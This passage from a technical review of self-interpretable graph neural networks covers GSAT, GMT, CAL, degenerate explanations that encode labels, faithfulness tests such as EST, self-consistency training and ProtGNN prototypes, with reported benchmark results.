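| MUTAG | 0.91 (IB-subgraph) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| MNIST-75sp | 0.73 (GraphMask) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Spurious-Motif, *b* = 0.5 | 0.78 (DIR) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Spurious-Motif, *b* = 0.7 | 0.78 (DIR) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Spurious-Motif, *b* = 0.9 | 0.72 (PGExplainer) | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

The re-run reproduced the near-perfect results on BA-2motifs and MUTAG. On Spurious-Motif, GSAT trained from scratch was no better than the best competing method in 2022, and the re-run gave lower scores.

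GSAT was also more stable than the post-hoc explainers. On BA-2motifs, the standard deviation across runs was 0.005 for GSAT and 0.09 for PGExplainer. Miao and colleagues argue that post-hoc explainers are less stable because they feed subgraphs to a network trained only on whole graphs, so the results depend on how that particular network responds to them. GSAT trains its classifier on thinned graphs from the start.

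On MUTAG, Miao and colleagues divided all the molecules between training and validation, then scored the explanations on mutagens with a nitro or amino group. The result needs some caution because the scored molecules were not new to the model.

AUROC can also overstate the quality of a highlighted subgraph. In the re-run on Spurious-Motif with *b* = 0.5, GSAT's AUROC was 0.74, but only 47% of its five top-scoring edges belonged to the correct shape. With *b* = 0.9, that share was 35%.

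The model that located the shape better did not always classify the graphs better. At *b* = 0.5, plain GIN classified 40% of the test graphs correctly and GSAT 53%, where guessing among the three classes gives 33%. The fine-tuned GSAT located the shape much better, with an AUROC of 0.86, but its accuracy was 47%. On other datasets, GSAT was about as accurate as the network it was built on. On MNIST-75sp, for example, GSAT reached 96.2% and the original network 95.7%.

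Miao and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. On Spurious-Motif with *b* = 0.5, the full model's AUROC was 0.80 in this experiment. It fell to 0.66 without the penalty, 0.60 without the random draws and 0.63 without either, so the penalty helped on this test only when combined with randomness. With PNA, a more expressive base network, the AUROC was 0.83 with the full design and 0.79 with neither part, so the results depend a good deal on the base network.

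### What the proof guarantees

In theory, GSAT should ignore patterns like the misleading bases in Spurious-Motif. Miao and colleagues assumed that each graph contains a subgraph that determines its label, apart from independent noise, and that the label in turn determines the subgraph. They proved that, under these conditions, this subgraph is an optimal solution of the bottleneck objective for any β between 0 and 1.

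BA-2motifs meets the second condition because each class has one shape. BAMultiShapes doesn't, because three different pairs of shapes all lead to class 1. MUTAG also fails it if either a nitro group or an amino group can make a molecule mutagenic.

Even where the conditions hold, the objective can have more than one optimal solution. Suppose that every base graph in BA-2motifs is a tree. An extractor that selected only the triangle in a house, and nothing in a graph with a ring, would reveal the class perfectly and keep no other information, so it would satisfy the objective as well as one that selected the whole shapes. The theorem also concerns the ideal objective, while training minimises a bound on it using limited data and may not reach the minimum.

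### Two variants

*Improving Subgraph Recognition with Variational Graph Information Bottleneck* (Yu, Cao and He, 2022) proposes the variational graph information bottleneck (VGIB), which has the same aim as GSAT but adds noise to the node vectors and leaves the edges unchanged. Each node has a probability of keeping its vector. Otherwise, the model replaces the vector with random noise that has the same mean and variance as the graph's node vectors. In nitromethane, GSAT might cut a nitrogen–oxygen bond, whereas VGIB would keep the bond and replace the oxygen's vector with noise. The user sees the nodes whose probability of keeping their vectors exceeds a threshold.

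Causal attention learning (CAL), from *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (Sui, Wang and colleagues, 2022), uses soft scores to divide each node and edge between a "causal" part and a "trivial" part, without random draws of edges or a prior *r*. Each part gets its own vector. Training requires the causal part to predict the label and pushes the prediction from the trivial part towards equal probabilities for all classes. CAL then adds the trivial vector of another graph to the causal vector and requires the same label. On Spurious-Motif, this would mean combining a house with the base from a different graph, so that the base stops being a useful clue. GSAT does not train on such recombined examples and relies on its penalty to make the base unreliable.

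### Soft scores and sampled subgraphs

The bottleneck objective concerns an average over many thinned graphs: sample a subgraph, classify it, repeat, and average the predictions. A graph with 26 edges has about 67 million possible subgraphs, so computing the exact average is impractical. Chen and colleagues argue that existing models replace it with something different. They give the classifier one soft graph, in which every edge is present with its score as a weight. This amounts to averaging the subgraphs first and classifying the average, and in general

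$$f\big(\mathbb{E}[G_S]\big) \neq \mathbb{E}\big[f(G_S)\big]$$

where *f* is the classifier and 𝔼 stands for the average over sampled subgraphs.

A classifier's output on the soft graph can differ from its average output over sampled subgraphs. Suppose a classifier detects nitro groups by adding up the weights of a nitrogen's bonds to oxygen, subtracting 1 and replacing negative results with 0. It outputs 1 for a nitro group and 0 for a nitroso group. If both bonds of a nitro group have a probability of 0.4, their weights in the soft graph add up to 0.8, so the output is 0. Both bonds appear in 16% of sampled subgraphs, so the average output is 0.16. Raising one probability to 0.5 increases the average to 0.20 but leaves the soft graph's output at 0, so training on the soft graph would give the extractor no signal that this bond matters.

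Chen and colleagues proved that the two quantities differ even without nonlinear steps like this one, in a purely linear GNN with more than one round of message passing. This happens because a message can cross the same edge twice, as when the carbon's own contribution comes back to it from the nitrogen. If the bond has a probability of 0.7, both crossings happen in 70% of samples, but the soft graph multiplies the message by 0.7 twice, which leaves 0.49. In tests with one to five layers, the gap was smallest with one.

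GSAT's random draws don't remove the problem, because at a temperature of 1 they produce fractional weights instead of subgraphs.

To see whether this affects explanations, Chen and colleagues replaced the learned edge scores with random ones of the same mean and spread and measured how much the predictions changed. If a prediction depends on which edges the extractor selected, randomizing the scores should change it a lot. On BA-2motifs and MUTAG, GSAT's predictions changed only a half to a third as much as those of a model that averaged over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs, a weakness that GSAT's almost perfect AUROC on both datasets did not reveal.

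### Sampling and then deleting edges

Chen and colleagues propose two remedies under the name GMT (Graph Multilinear neT). GMT-lin applies the edge scores in only one round of message passing, so no message is multiplied by them twice. This adds no computation, but the other rounds use every edge at full strength, so information can still travel along edges that the explanation leaves out.

GMT-sam follows the definition more directly. During training, it samples subgraphs in which each edge is either present or absent, and averages the classifier's predictions over them. It treats the draws as smooth when computing gradients. After this training, it freezes the extractor and trains a new classifier on the extractor's soft scores, so that a prediction needs only one pass. With 100 samples, an epoch on BA-2motifs took 6.3 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for GSAT.

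Sampling made the model more likely to reach the trivial solution, in which all probabilities equal *r*. On BA-2motifs, the model needed a gentler start to avoid this, such as an initial *r* of 1.

On Spurious-Motif, GMT-sam raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.86 for *b* = 0.5, from 0.73 to 0.85 for *b* = 0.7 and from 0.65 to 0.73 for *b* = 0.9. GMT-lin did better for *b* = 0.9, with 0.81. The fine-tuned GSAT of 2022 had already reached 0.84 to 0.86 for all three values of *b*, so starting from a trained network may help as much as sampling does, although the GSAT results come from a separate set of experiments.

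The accuracy figures show where the improvement in prediction came from:

| Model on Spurious-Motif | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = 0.7 | *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 47% | 44% | 45% |
| GSAT with a new classifier | 47% | 45% | 48% |
| GMT-sam with its original classifier | 47% | 49% | 47% |
| GMT-sam with a new classifier, plain soft scores | 48% | 44% | 41% |
| GMT-sam with a new classifier, lowest scores set to 0 | 60% | 54% | 56% |

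Better edge scores alone hardly improved accuracy, and neither did adding a new classifier that received all of the scores. Accuracy rose much more when Chen and colleagues also set the lowest scores to zero, which removes those edges from the classifier's input. They chose this method from nine ways of passing the scores to the classifier. Apparently, a classifier can keep using the misleading base if it still receives it at reduced strength.

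Deleting edges also makes the explanation easier to interpret, because a deleted edge can't carry a message. *Combining Stochastic Explainers and Subgraph Neural Networks can Increase Expressivity and Interpretability* (Spinelli, Guerra et al., 2023) likewise rounds edge scores to 0 or 1, because soft weights can themselves act as evidence. A classifier might, for example, learn that a certain pattern of weights means "mutagen", regardless of which atoms the edges connect. The model classified 92% of the MUTAG molecules correctly, compared with 89% for GIN, though the difference was smaller than the variation between test splits.

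Neither sampling nor deletion ensures that the extractor picks the right edges. *MetaGMT* (Bhattacharya, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) reports that GMT can still base its explanations on spurious correlations. Tai, Zhong and colleagues found that models of this general kind give different explanations when only the random seed changes (*Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*).

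## When the selected subgraph does not explain the prediction

An extractor can delete edges outright, give the same result on every training run, and still select a subgraph that has nothing to do with the prediction. This can happen because the extractor processes the whole graph before selecting anything, so it can infer the label and pass it to the classifier through its choice of subgraph.

### A code between extractor and classifier

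Suppose the task is to tell nitromethane from nitrosomethane, which has one oxygen instead of two. With hydrogens left out, both molecules have exactly one carbon and one nitrogen, so the presence of either atom doesn't distinguish them. The extractor runs two rounds of message passing, and in each round every atom's vector is added to those of its neighbours. A small MLP then takes each atom's vector and either marks the atom or leaves it unmarked, and the classifier receives only the marked atoms.

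| | Nitromethane | Nitrosomethane |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon's vector after two rounds | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 1) |
| Nitrogen's vector after two rounds | (2, 4, 4) | (2, 3, 2) |
| Atom that the extractor marks | carbon | nitrogen |
| Classifier's rule | carbon means "nitro" | nitrogen means "nitroso" |

The last coordinate of the carbon's vector differs because it includes the oxygens two bonds away. The MLP can therefore learn to mark the carbon in one molecule and the nitrogen in the other. The number of oxygens decides the label, and the model always predicts it correctly, but the user sees a highlighted carbon and no highlighted oxygen.

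Nothing in the training objective discourages this solution. If the loss includes a penalty for each marked atom, the penalty for marking the three atoms of the nitro group is three times that for marking the carbon, and the classification error is zero either way. The code is also arbitrary, because a second model could mark the nitrogen in nitromethane and the carbon in nitrosomethane. Both models would classify perfectly but give opposite explanations.

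### Degenerate explanations can minimise the loss

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them*, call such explanations degenerate because they encode the label but are unrelated to how the model infers it. In their analysis, the harmless parts form an "anchor set" of nodes, one for each class, that all appear in every graph in the dataset. In the example, these are the carbon and the nitrogen. A model that predicts accurately but highlights only anchor nodes must be using something else in the graph.

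Azzolin and colleagues proved that if a dataset has an anchor set and the graph fully determines the label, some extractor and classifier can reach the lowest possible loss by using the anchor nodes as a code for the label. The theorem covers GSAT, CAL, GMT-lin, LRI (which has the same loss as GSAT) and SMGNN, which penalises the average score and pushes scores towards 0 or 1.

For GSAT, the proof adds up the two parts of the loss, classification error and a penalty on node scores. The classifier reads the code by checking which anchor node has the higher weight. The code is always right, so the classification error is zero. Unmarked nodes have the uninformative score *r* and add no penalty, while the one marked node has a score of 1 and adds ln(1/*r*). If every score is either *r* or 1 and at least one node has a score of 1, as the proof assumes, no explanation can have a lower loss.

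CAL has no size penalty. Its loss can reach zero with either the code or the correct explanation, so the loss does not favor one over the other.

An anchor set is a strong requirement, but Azzolin and colleagues extended the result to small subgraphs that need not occur in every graph. Each class has its own list of subgraphs, and each graph must contain at least one from its class's list. If these subgraphs are no larger than the correct explanation, using them as a code incurs no larger penalty. On BA-2motifs, for example, an extractor could mark one edge in a graph with a ring and two adjacent edges in a graph with a house. Both patterns occur in every graph, and both are smaller than the planted shapes.

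The theorem shows that a degenerate solution exists, but not that training will find it. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* that SMGNN's scores in fact identified the planted shapes in BA-2motifs with an AUROC of 0.99.

### Faithfulness tests that miss the failure

Checking whether a test detects degenerate explanations requires known examples, which Azzolin and colleagues produced deliberately. They found that someone who controls training can plant such explanations, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. Planted explanations could hide a model's use of a sensitive attribute. They can also match what people expect to see, so an explanation that agrees with a known answer may still be degenerate.

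They used GSAT, SMGNN and DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the nodes, on four datasets:

- RBGV is artificial. Each graph has randomly connected red and blue nodes, plus one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. The label depends on whether there are more blue nodes than red ones.
- MNISTsp contains graphs of handwritten digits, whose background pixels served as the harmless part.
- MUTAG contains molecules.
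- SST2P contains sentences labelled by sentiment. Each has exactly one comma and one full stop, which are isolated nodes.

Each faithfulness test could try up to 50 changes to a graph. A sufficiency test rejects an explanation if any change outside it alters the predicted label. A necessity test rejects an explanation if any change to it leaves the label the same. An ideal test would reject every planted explanation. The table gives the share each test rejected for GSAT.

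| Test | What it changes | RBGV | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | removes everything outside the explanation | 12% | 65% | 21% | 51% |
| RFid− | removes random edges outside it | 11% | 99% | 70% | 14% |
| Suf | replaces the rest with part of another graph | 3% | 99% | 99% | 7% |
| Fid+ | removes the explanation | 15% | 38% | 5% | 19% |
| RFid+ | removes random edges in the explanation | – | 61% | 61% | – |
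| Nec | removes edges in the explanation | – | 44% | 53% | – |
| CF | randomises the scores | 50% | 95% | 68% | 37% |
| EST | removes any combination of parts outside the explanation | 49% | 100% | 94% | 62% |

A dash means that the explanation had no edges to remove. CF, the randomisation test from Chen and colleagues, was the only older test that ran on every dataset without failing badly on any of them. But it failed with another model, SMGNN, rejecting only 5% of that model's explanations on RBGV.

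A small example shows why Fid− and RFid− miss the code. Suppose an RBGV graph has six red nodes and four blue ones. The extractor marks the green node when there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise, so here it marks green. Fid− removes everything except the green node. That leaves no red or blue nodes, which counts as a tie, so the extractor marks green again and the prediction stays the same. RFid− removes only edges, which never changes the number of red or blue nodes, so it cannot detect the code either.

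In a necessity test, deleting the green node breaks the code and may change the prediction, which makes the node look necessary. Azzolin and colleagues therefore consider necessity unsuitable for finding this failure.

Their new test, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), considers every graph *G*′ that contains the explanation *R* and is itself part of the input graph *G*:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

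Here *f* is the whole model, including the extractor, and *d* measures the difference between two predictions. In the RBGV case, EST could keep the green node, two of the red nodes and all four blue ones. Blue would then be the majority, so the prediction would change and EST would reject the explanation.

Proszewska and Siddharth's sufficiency measure averages results over randomly thinned graphs, whereas EST searches for the worst result. A single counterexample is therefore enough for EST to reject an explanation that holds under most changes to the graph.

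EST was the best or nearly the best test for every model and dataset, but it still missed about half of the planted explanations on RBGV. It can check only a sample of the possible subgraphs, and removing random nodes probably rarely reverses a large majority. With a larger budget, the share it rejected rose to about 65%, while the other tests levelled off at about 17% or did not improve.

EST can also reject a faithful explanation if one of the smaller graphs is so unusual that the model misclassifies it. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms to reduce the risk of approving a deceptive explanation. The opposite error is harder to avoid, because an explanation that marks the entire graph leaves nothing to remove and so always passes.

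### Degenerate explanations after ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the same models with their usual losses, choosing settings that encouraged small explanations. DIR kept 1% of the nodes on RBGV and 10% on SST2P, instead of its usual 50% and 60%. They left DIR's results on MNISTsp and MUTAG out of the table because its accuracy there was too low for the explanations to be worth testing.

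| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100% | 59% | 12% |
| RBGV | DIR | 98% | 70% | 28% |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 99% | 87% | 54% |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 87% | 100% | 69% |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 81% | 65% | 51% |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 78% | 75% | 62% |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| SST2P | DIR | 83% | 50% | 38% |
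| SST2P | SMGNN | 83% | 4% | 2% |

DIR and SMGNN did produce codes like the one in the theorem. Both highlighted green and violet nodes on RBGV. SMGNN highlighted the background on MNISTsp, and its AUROC for finding the digit was 0.43, worse than guessing. DIR highlighted punctuation and common function words on SST2P, yet classified 83% of the sentences correctly. The theorem doesn't cover DIR, which selects a fixed share of nodes, but DIR's results show that fixing the share doesn't prevent such codes if the share is too small.

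Other runs avoided the problem. GSAT found the strokes of the digits on MNISTsp, and SMGNN highlighted emotional words on SST2P. GSAT's perfect result on SST2P is less impressive because it marked whole sentences. The MUTAG results are also less clear than those on RBGV. GSAT and SMGNN highlighted single atoms with little connection to the class, but some of the rejections may have occurred because the broken molecules were unlike anything in the training data.

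Researchers working on text had already found models that encode the label in trivial parts of a sentence. One remedy, from 2019, adds a second classifier trained to predict the label from what the extractor leaves out. The extractor then has to include all the useful evidence to make the second classifier fail. Azzolin and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because DIR uses a similar idea and still gave degenerate explanations. The remedy can also make explanations larger by adding redundant or spurious clues.

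### The smallest subgraph that keeps the label

Codes work only if the classifier treats the mark as a signal. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* examines a more favourable case, in which the classifier correctly labels any graph it receives, including a fragment. In the toy example, this classifier would not classify a lone carbon as a nitro compound.

Under this assumption, and with all-or-nothing scores, a perfectly accurate model minimises its loss only if it always selects a smallest subgraph that has the same label as the whole graph. This result applies to models that penalise subgraph size and to models with GSAT's bottleneck loss. The first version of the work called these smallest subgraphs "trivial explanations", and the final version calls them "minimal explanations".

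A prime implicant explanation has to meet a stricter condition than a minimal explanation, which only needs to produce the right label when the classifier sees it alone. With a prime implicant explanation, the prediction must stay the same whichever other parts of the graph are added back, and no smaller part of the explanation may have this property.

The smallest subgraph that keeps a graph's label also explains the label when the class is defined by the presence of something. If a nitro group makes a molecule mutagenic, the smallest subgraph labelled "mutagen" is a nitro group, and adding more atoms cannot change that label. This supports using subgraph-selecting models to search for motifs. They are less useful for the other class, because any single atom of a molecule without a nitro group is labelled "non-mutagen", which makes the smallest explanation an arbitrary atom.

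Minimal explanations and prime implicant explanations can also differ. In BAMultiShapes, a graph with a house, a grid and a wheel belongs to class 0, as does a graph with none of these shapes. A single node contains no shapes, so it also has label 0 and is a minimal explanation. But adding back the house and the grid would change the label to 1. If the random part of the graph contains none of the three shapes, the prime implicant explanation consists of all three, which is the actual reason for the label.

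#### A class defined by any edge

Two rules can both place a triangle in the positive class. The first requires the graph to have at least one edge, and the second requires it to have no isolated nodes.

| Rule | Minimal explanation | Prime implicant explanation | Smallest explanation that is fully sufficient and has some necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one edge | any one edge | any one edge | all three edges |
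| No isolated node | any one edge | any two edges | any two edges |

Under the first rule, one edge is fully sufficient, because the graph stays positive whatever happens to the other two. It has zero necessity, because the other two edges keep the label positive if it is deleted. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* defines faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero if either is zero. A minimal explanation can therefore be correct, guarantee the prediction and still have zero faithfulness. This is the theorem on faithfulness, and its proof uses this case.

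An explanation has some degree of necessity only if it overlaps with every prime implicant explanation. In this case, it must include every edge, so it tells the user very little about which part of the graph was enough for the prediction.

The second rule shows a different weakness. An edge on its own is a two-node graph without isolated nodes, so it keeps the positive label. Any graph that is positive under both rules therefore has the same minimal explanations under both, and a user could not tell from them which rule the model had learned, even by collecting explanations over the whole dataset.

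The prime implicant explanations do differ. With one edge selected, adding back the third node without its edges would create an isolated node, so guaranteeing the prediction takes two edges. Such explanations grow with the graph. Reaching every node in a 25-node graph takes at least 13 edges. Finding a prime implicant explanation is also impractical in general, because it can require checking the model on every possible subgraph.

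### Adding a channel for simple rules

Some rules are hard to show as a subgraph at all. If the label is "more blue nodes than red", highlighting a few blue nodes doesn't express the comparison. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* therefore proposes dual-channel GNNs. One channel is an ordinary subgraph-selecting model. The other adds up the feature vectors of all nodes and applies a linear model with few non-negligible weights:

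$$g_2(G) = \sigma\Big(W\sum_{u \in G} x_u\Big)$$

Here *x* is a node's feature vector, *W* holds the learned weights and σ is the sigmoid. For the colour task, the entire rule is a positive weight on blue and an equal negative weight on red. A small network combines the two channels' outputs. Training encourages it to ignore the channel it doesn't need and to treat the outputs as nearly yes-or-no values, so that people can also read how the network combines them.

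Three artificial tasks tested whether a dual-channel model built on SMGNN would use the right channel. In RedBlueNodes, the model predicts which node colour is more common. In TopoFeature, it predicts whether a graph has both a cycle and at least two red nodes, and in GOODMotif, which shape the graph contains.

| Task | Channel used | Accuracy | Without subgraph channel | Without rule channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
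| RedBlueNodes | rule | 100% | 99% | 50% |
| TopoFeature | both | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| GOODMotif | subgraph | 93% | 34% | 93% |

The model used its rule and subgraph channels as intended in all three tasks. On TopoFeature, the rule channel responded to two or more red nodes, and the subgraph channel found the cycle.

The second channel also improved accuracy on some unfamiliar graphs. On two TopoFeature test sets with larger graphs or different base graphs, accuracy rose from 55% to 93% and from 75% to 98%. On GOODMotif, it rose from 65% to 82% on one such set but fell from 62% to 43% on the other.

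Adding a second channel changed accuracy little on real data. On MUTAG, SMGNN reached 79% with one channel and 80% with two, and the two-channel model relied on the subgraph channel. On a sentiment dataset, the two-channel model relied on the rule channel and reached 87%, compared with 86% for plain SMGNN. The links between words apparently added little beyond a weighted sum of word features.

The remedy is only partial because the rule channel reduces what the subgraph has to express but does not prevent the subgraph channel from using a code. That channel is still an extractor and a classifier trained with the same kind of loss.

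### Giving a model its own explanation

Another check is to feed the selected subgraph back into the model and see whether the extractor selects the same parts again. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, call agreement between the two passes self-consistency. They argue that if a subgraph preserves the evidence for a prediction, the second pass should produce the same explanation. Existing models often fail this check, mostly by changing the scores of edges outside the correct explanation.

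The self-consistency check cannot replace a test like EST. Given only the green node from the RBGV example, the extractor finds no red or blue nodes and marks the green node again, so the explanation is self-consistent but still degenerate. A model can also keep its prediction while its edge scores change, so inconsistency doesn't prove that the first explanation was wrong.

#### Why the scores change

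Tai and colleagues trace the changes to message passing. Suppose the extractor gives nitromethane's carbon–nitrogen bond a score of 0.2 and each nitrogen–oxygen bond a score of 0.9. On the first pass, one round of simple message passing gives the nitrogen the vector (1, 1, 2). On the second, the scores scale the messages, and the vector becomes (0.2, 1, 1.8). The extractor computes its scores from these vectors, so it can score the same bond differently even though its weights haven't changed.

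Tai and colleagues suggest that some edges remain stable because the model learns a firm positive or negative signal for them, while its signal for the other edges depends on their surroundings. When training must keep the total score low, fewer edges can have a positive signal, and if the pressure to lower the score is extreme, even important edges lose theirs.

Tai and colleagues' evidence comes from SMGNN on BA-2motifs. As they strengthened the size penalty, changes in the scores of important edges became more closely tied to changes in the edges around them. Accuracy was about 95% to 97% with weaker penalties, then fell to 93% and 81% as the penalty increased. They present the three groups of edges as a hypothesis because they infer the groups from how scores behave and don't observe them in the network.

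The stability on this dataset may also have a simpler explanation. All nodes in BA-2motifs start with the same features, so edges differ only in their surroundings. The edges of a house mostly border other edges of the house, which also have high scores, so their surroundings change little on the second pass.

#### Training for consistency

Tai and colleagues first train the model as usual. To make it more consistent, they then freeze the GNN that computes the node vectors and continue training the extractor and classifier with an extra loss, the absolute difference between the first and second sets of scores.

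The follow-up work proposes a cheaper method that needs no further training of the extractor, called self-denoising. It lowers an edge's score *m* according to how much the score changes on the second pass:

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\,|m^{(1)}-m^{(2)}|)\,m^{(1)}\big)$$

With η = 1, an edge whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.3 gets a new score of 0.4, while an edge that stays at 0.7 keeps its score and now ranks higher. The second pass adds 4% to 6% to the computing time.

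The table gives AUROC against the known explanations on two molecule datasets, from the follow-up.

| Model | Benzene, original | Benzene, self-denoising | Benzene, consistency training | Mutagenicity, original | Mutagenicity, self-denoising | Mutagenicity, consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "GAT" | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| CAL | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
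| SMGNN | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GSAT | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The model labelled "GAT" scores edges with an MLP and a sigmoid, like the others, but has no penalty on size. This is not softmax attention between neighbours, so the model's AUROC of 0.99 on BA-2motifs doesn't conflict with the poor overlap that Proszewska and Siddharth found for graph attention.

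Consistency training helped most on Benzene, where the original explanations were weakest. It also reduced the share of graphs whose predicted class changed when SMGNN received only its own explanation, from 2.1% to 1.0% on Benzene and from 1.7% to 0.6% on Mutagenicity. On Mutagenicity, SMGNN's average edge score also fell from 0.21 to 0.10, so its explanations became more selective.

The "GAT" result on Mutagenicity shows how consistency training can go wrong. The average edge score rose from 0.89 to almost exactly 1. If every edge has a score of 1, the explanation is the whole graph, so the second pass must give the same result as the first. No predictions changed, so the model looked perfectly faithful, but its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.82. Adding a size penalty raised the AUROC to 0.98.

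Self-denoising gave smaller but steadier gains. It raised the AUROC for all four models on all four datasets tested, by at most 3.9 percentage points. After ten more epochs of training only the classifier, accuracy also rose by up to 8 points, except for GSAT on BA-2motifs, where it was already 100%.

As an earlier remedy, Tai and colleagues combined the explanations of several models trained with different random seeds. They attributed the differences between seeds to weak limits on explanation size, which let models mark redundant edges as important. Using five models takes about five times as much computing time as using one. Results improved further when they applied self-denoising before combining the models, so the two methods seem to remove partly different errors.

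The size penalty is hard to set because a weak one lets redundant edges into the subgraph, while a strong one can favour a degenerate explanation, in which the subgraph acts as a code for the label instead of showing the evidence for it. Accuracy is a poor guide to the right strength because a model can predict well in both cases.

### Prototype and filter models

None of these experiments tested prototype or graph-filter models. The theorem on degenerate explanations covers five models that score nodes or edges, and the result on minimal explanations covers only losses that penalise size or use GSAT's bottleneck. The self-consistency experiments used four models that score edges.

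Tai and colleagues group KerGNN, a filter model, with the prototype methods. They exclude this group because such models mainly explain a class or concept instead of scoring the edges of one graph. They make a partial exception for ProtGNN because one version selects a subgraph of limited size from the input. This makes it similar to SMGNN, so the same concerns may apply to that version.

A model that predicts directly from the similarity between its filters and parts of the input has no separate extractor that could send a code, so the theorem's construction doesn't apply to it. The model's explanations could still be unfaithful for other reasons.

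## Prototypes stored as vectors and projected onto training graphs

A prototype network classifies an input by how closely it matches learned reference cases. *ProtGNN* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adapted this design from image classifiers to graphs. The best-known image version, ProtoPNet (2019), identifies a bird by comparing patches of a photo with patches from training photos, such as the head of a particular species.

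### From a graph to a class score

ProtGNN uses an ordinary GNN, such as GIN, as its encoder. Its readout sums the node vectors or takes the maximum of each coordinate across them to get one vector *h* for the whole graph.

The model also stores a fixed number of prototypes for each class. Zhang and colleagues used five. Each prototype *p* is a vector of the same length as *h*, and the model converts the distance *d* between the two into a similarity:

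$$\mathrm{sim}(p,h)=\ln\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}, \qquad d=\|p-h\|$$

The constant ε is 0.0001 and keeps the result finite when the match is exact.

| Squared distance *d*² | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 9.21 | 4.61 | 2.40 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

The similarity falls steeply near an exact match and flattens out further away. A squared distance of only 0.01 halves it.

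A linear layer then multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class. Each prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, though training can change these weights. Suppose a model has two prototypes per class and still has its initial weights. A molecule has squared distances of 0.1 and 9 from the mutagen prototypes, and 1 and 9 from the non-mutagen ones. The class scores are 2.50 for mutagen and 0.80 for non-mutagen, which softmax turns into probabilities of 85% and 15%.

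A user can follow this arithmetic from the similarities onwards, but how the encoder computed *h* is as hard to follow as in GIN.

### The training loss

The loss adds three terms to the classification error. They control where the prototypes lie relative to the training graphs and to each other.

| Term | Weight | What it adds to the loss | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 0.10 | average squared distance from each graph to the nearest prototype of its own class | graphs that lie far from all of their class's prototypes |
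| Separation | 0.05 | minus the average squared distance from each graph to the nearest prototype of another class | graphs that lie close to another class's prototypes |
| Diversity | 0.01 | for each pair of prototypes in a class, the amount by which their cosine similarity exceeds 0.3 | near-duplicate prototypes |

If a graph's squared distance is 1 to the nearest prototype of its own class and 9 to the nearest prototype of another class, the first two terms together contribute 0.10 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = −0.35.

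Zhang and colleagues added the diversity term because some learned prototypes ended up very close to each other. The term penalizes pairs of prototypes whose cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, exceeds 0.3. Two prototypes with a similarity of 0.9 exceed this threshold by 0.6. The formula counts each pair twice and gives the term a weight of 0.01, so they add only 0.012 to the loss.

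Duplicates are likely when the model has more prototypes than it needs, and someone has to choose the number in advance. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2026) calls this a common drawback of prototype methods. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey mainly of image models, says that a few prototypes are easier for people to read, but a larger number lets the model learn more meaningful ones.

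### Finding a subgraph for each prototype

These loss terms train each prototype as a vector with no nodes or edges, and it may not match the vector of any real graph. ProtGNN therefore periodically projects each prototype onto a training subgraph. It finds the subgraph with the nearest vector among the training graphs of the prototype's class, and moves the prototype to that vector. The user sees this subgraph as the prototype.

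ProtGNN uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Go programs use to choose moves, because checking every subgraph would take too long. A molecule with 18 atoms has more than 260,000 possible subsets of atoms, and the encoder would have to run on each connected subset in every training molecule of the class.

The search starts with a whole training graph and removes outlying nodes, preferring those with few neighbours so that the rest stays connected. At each step, it picks the removal *a* with the highest value of

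$$Q(a)+\lambda\,R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+C(a)}$$

*R* is the similarity between the prototype and the subgraph that remains after the removal. *Q* is the average similarity at the end of earlier paths that included this removal, *C* is the number of those paths, and *N* is the number of earlier paths through any of the removals available at this step. The constant λ is 5. If *R* is 2.4 and *N* is 4, the second term is 24 for an untried removal and 6 for one the search has tried three times. The search therefore tries a variety of removals first and later concentrates on those that led to close matches.

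A path ends when five or fewer nodes remain. After 20 paths, the search returns the most similar subgraph it has found, which may not be the most similar one that exists. If each step removes a single node, the result can't have fewer than five nodes. A nitro group has only three atoms, so a prototype containing one would also include at least two other atoms.

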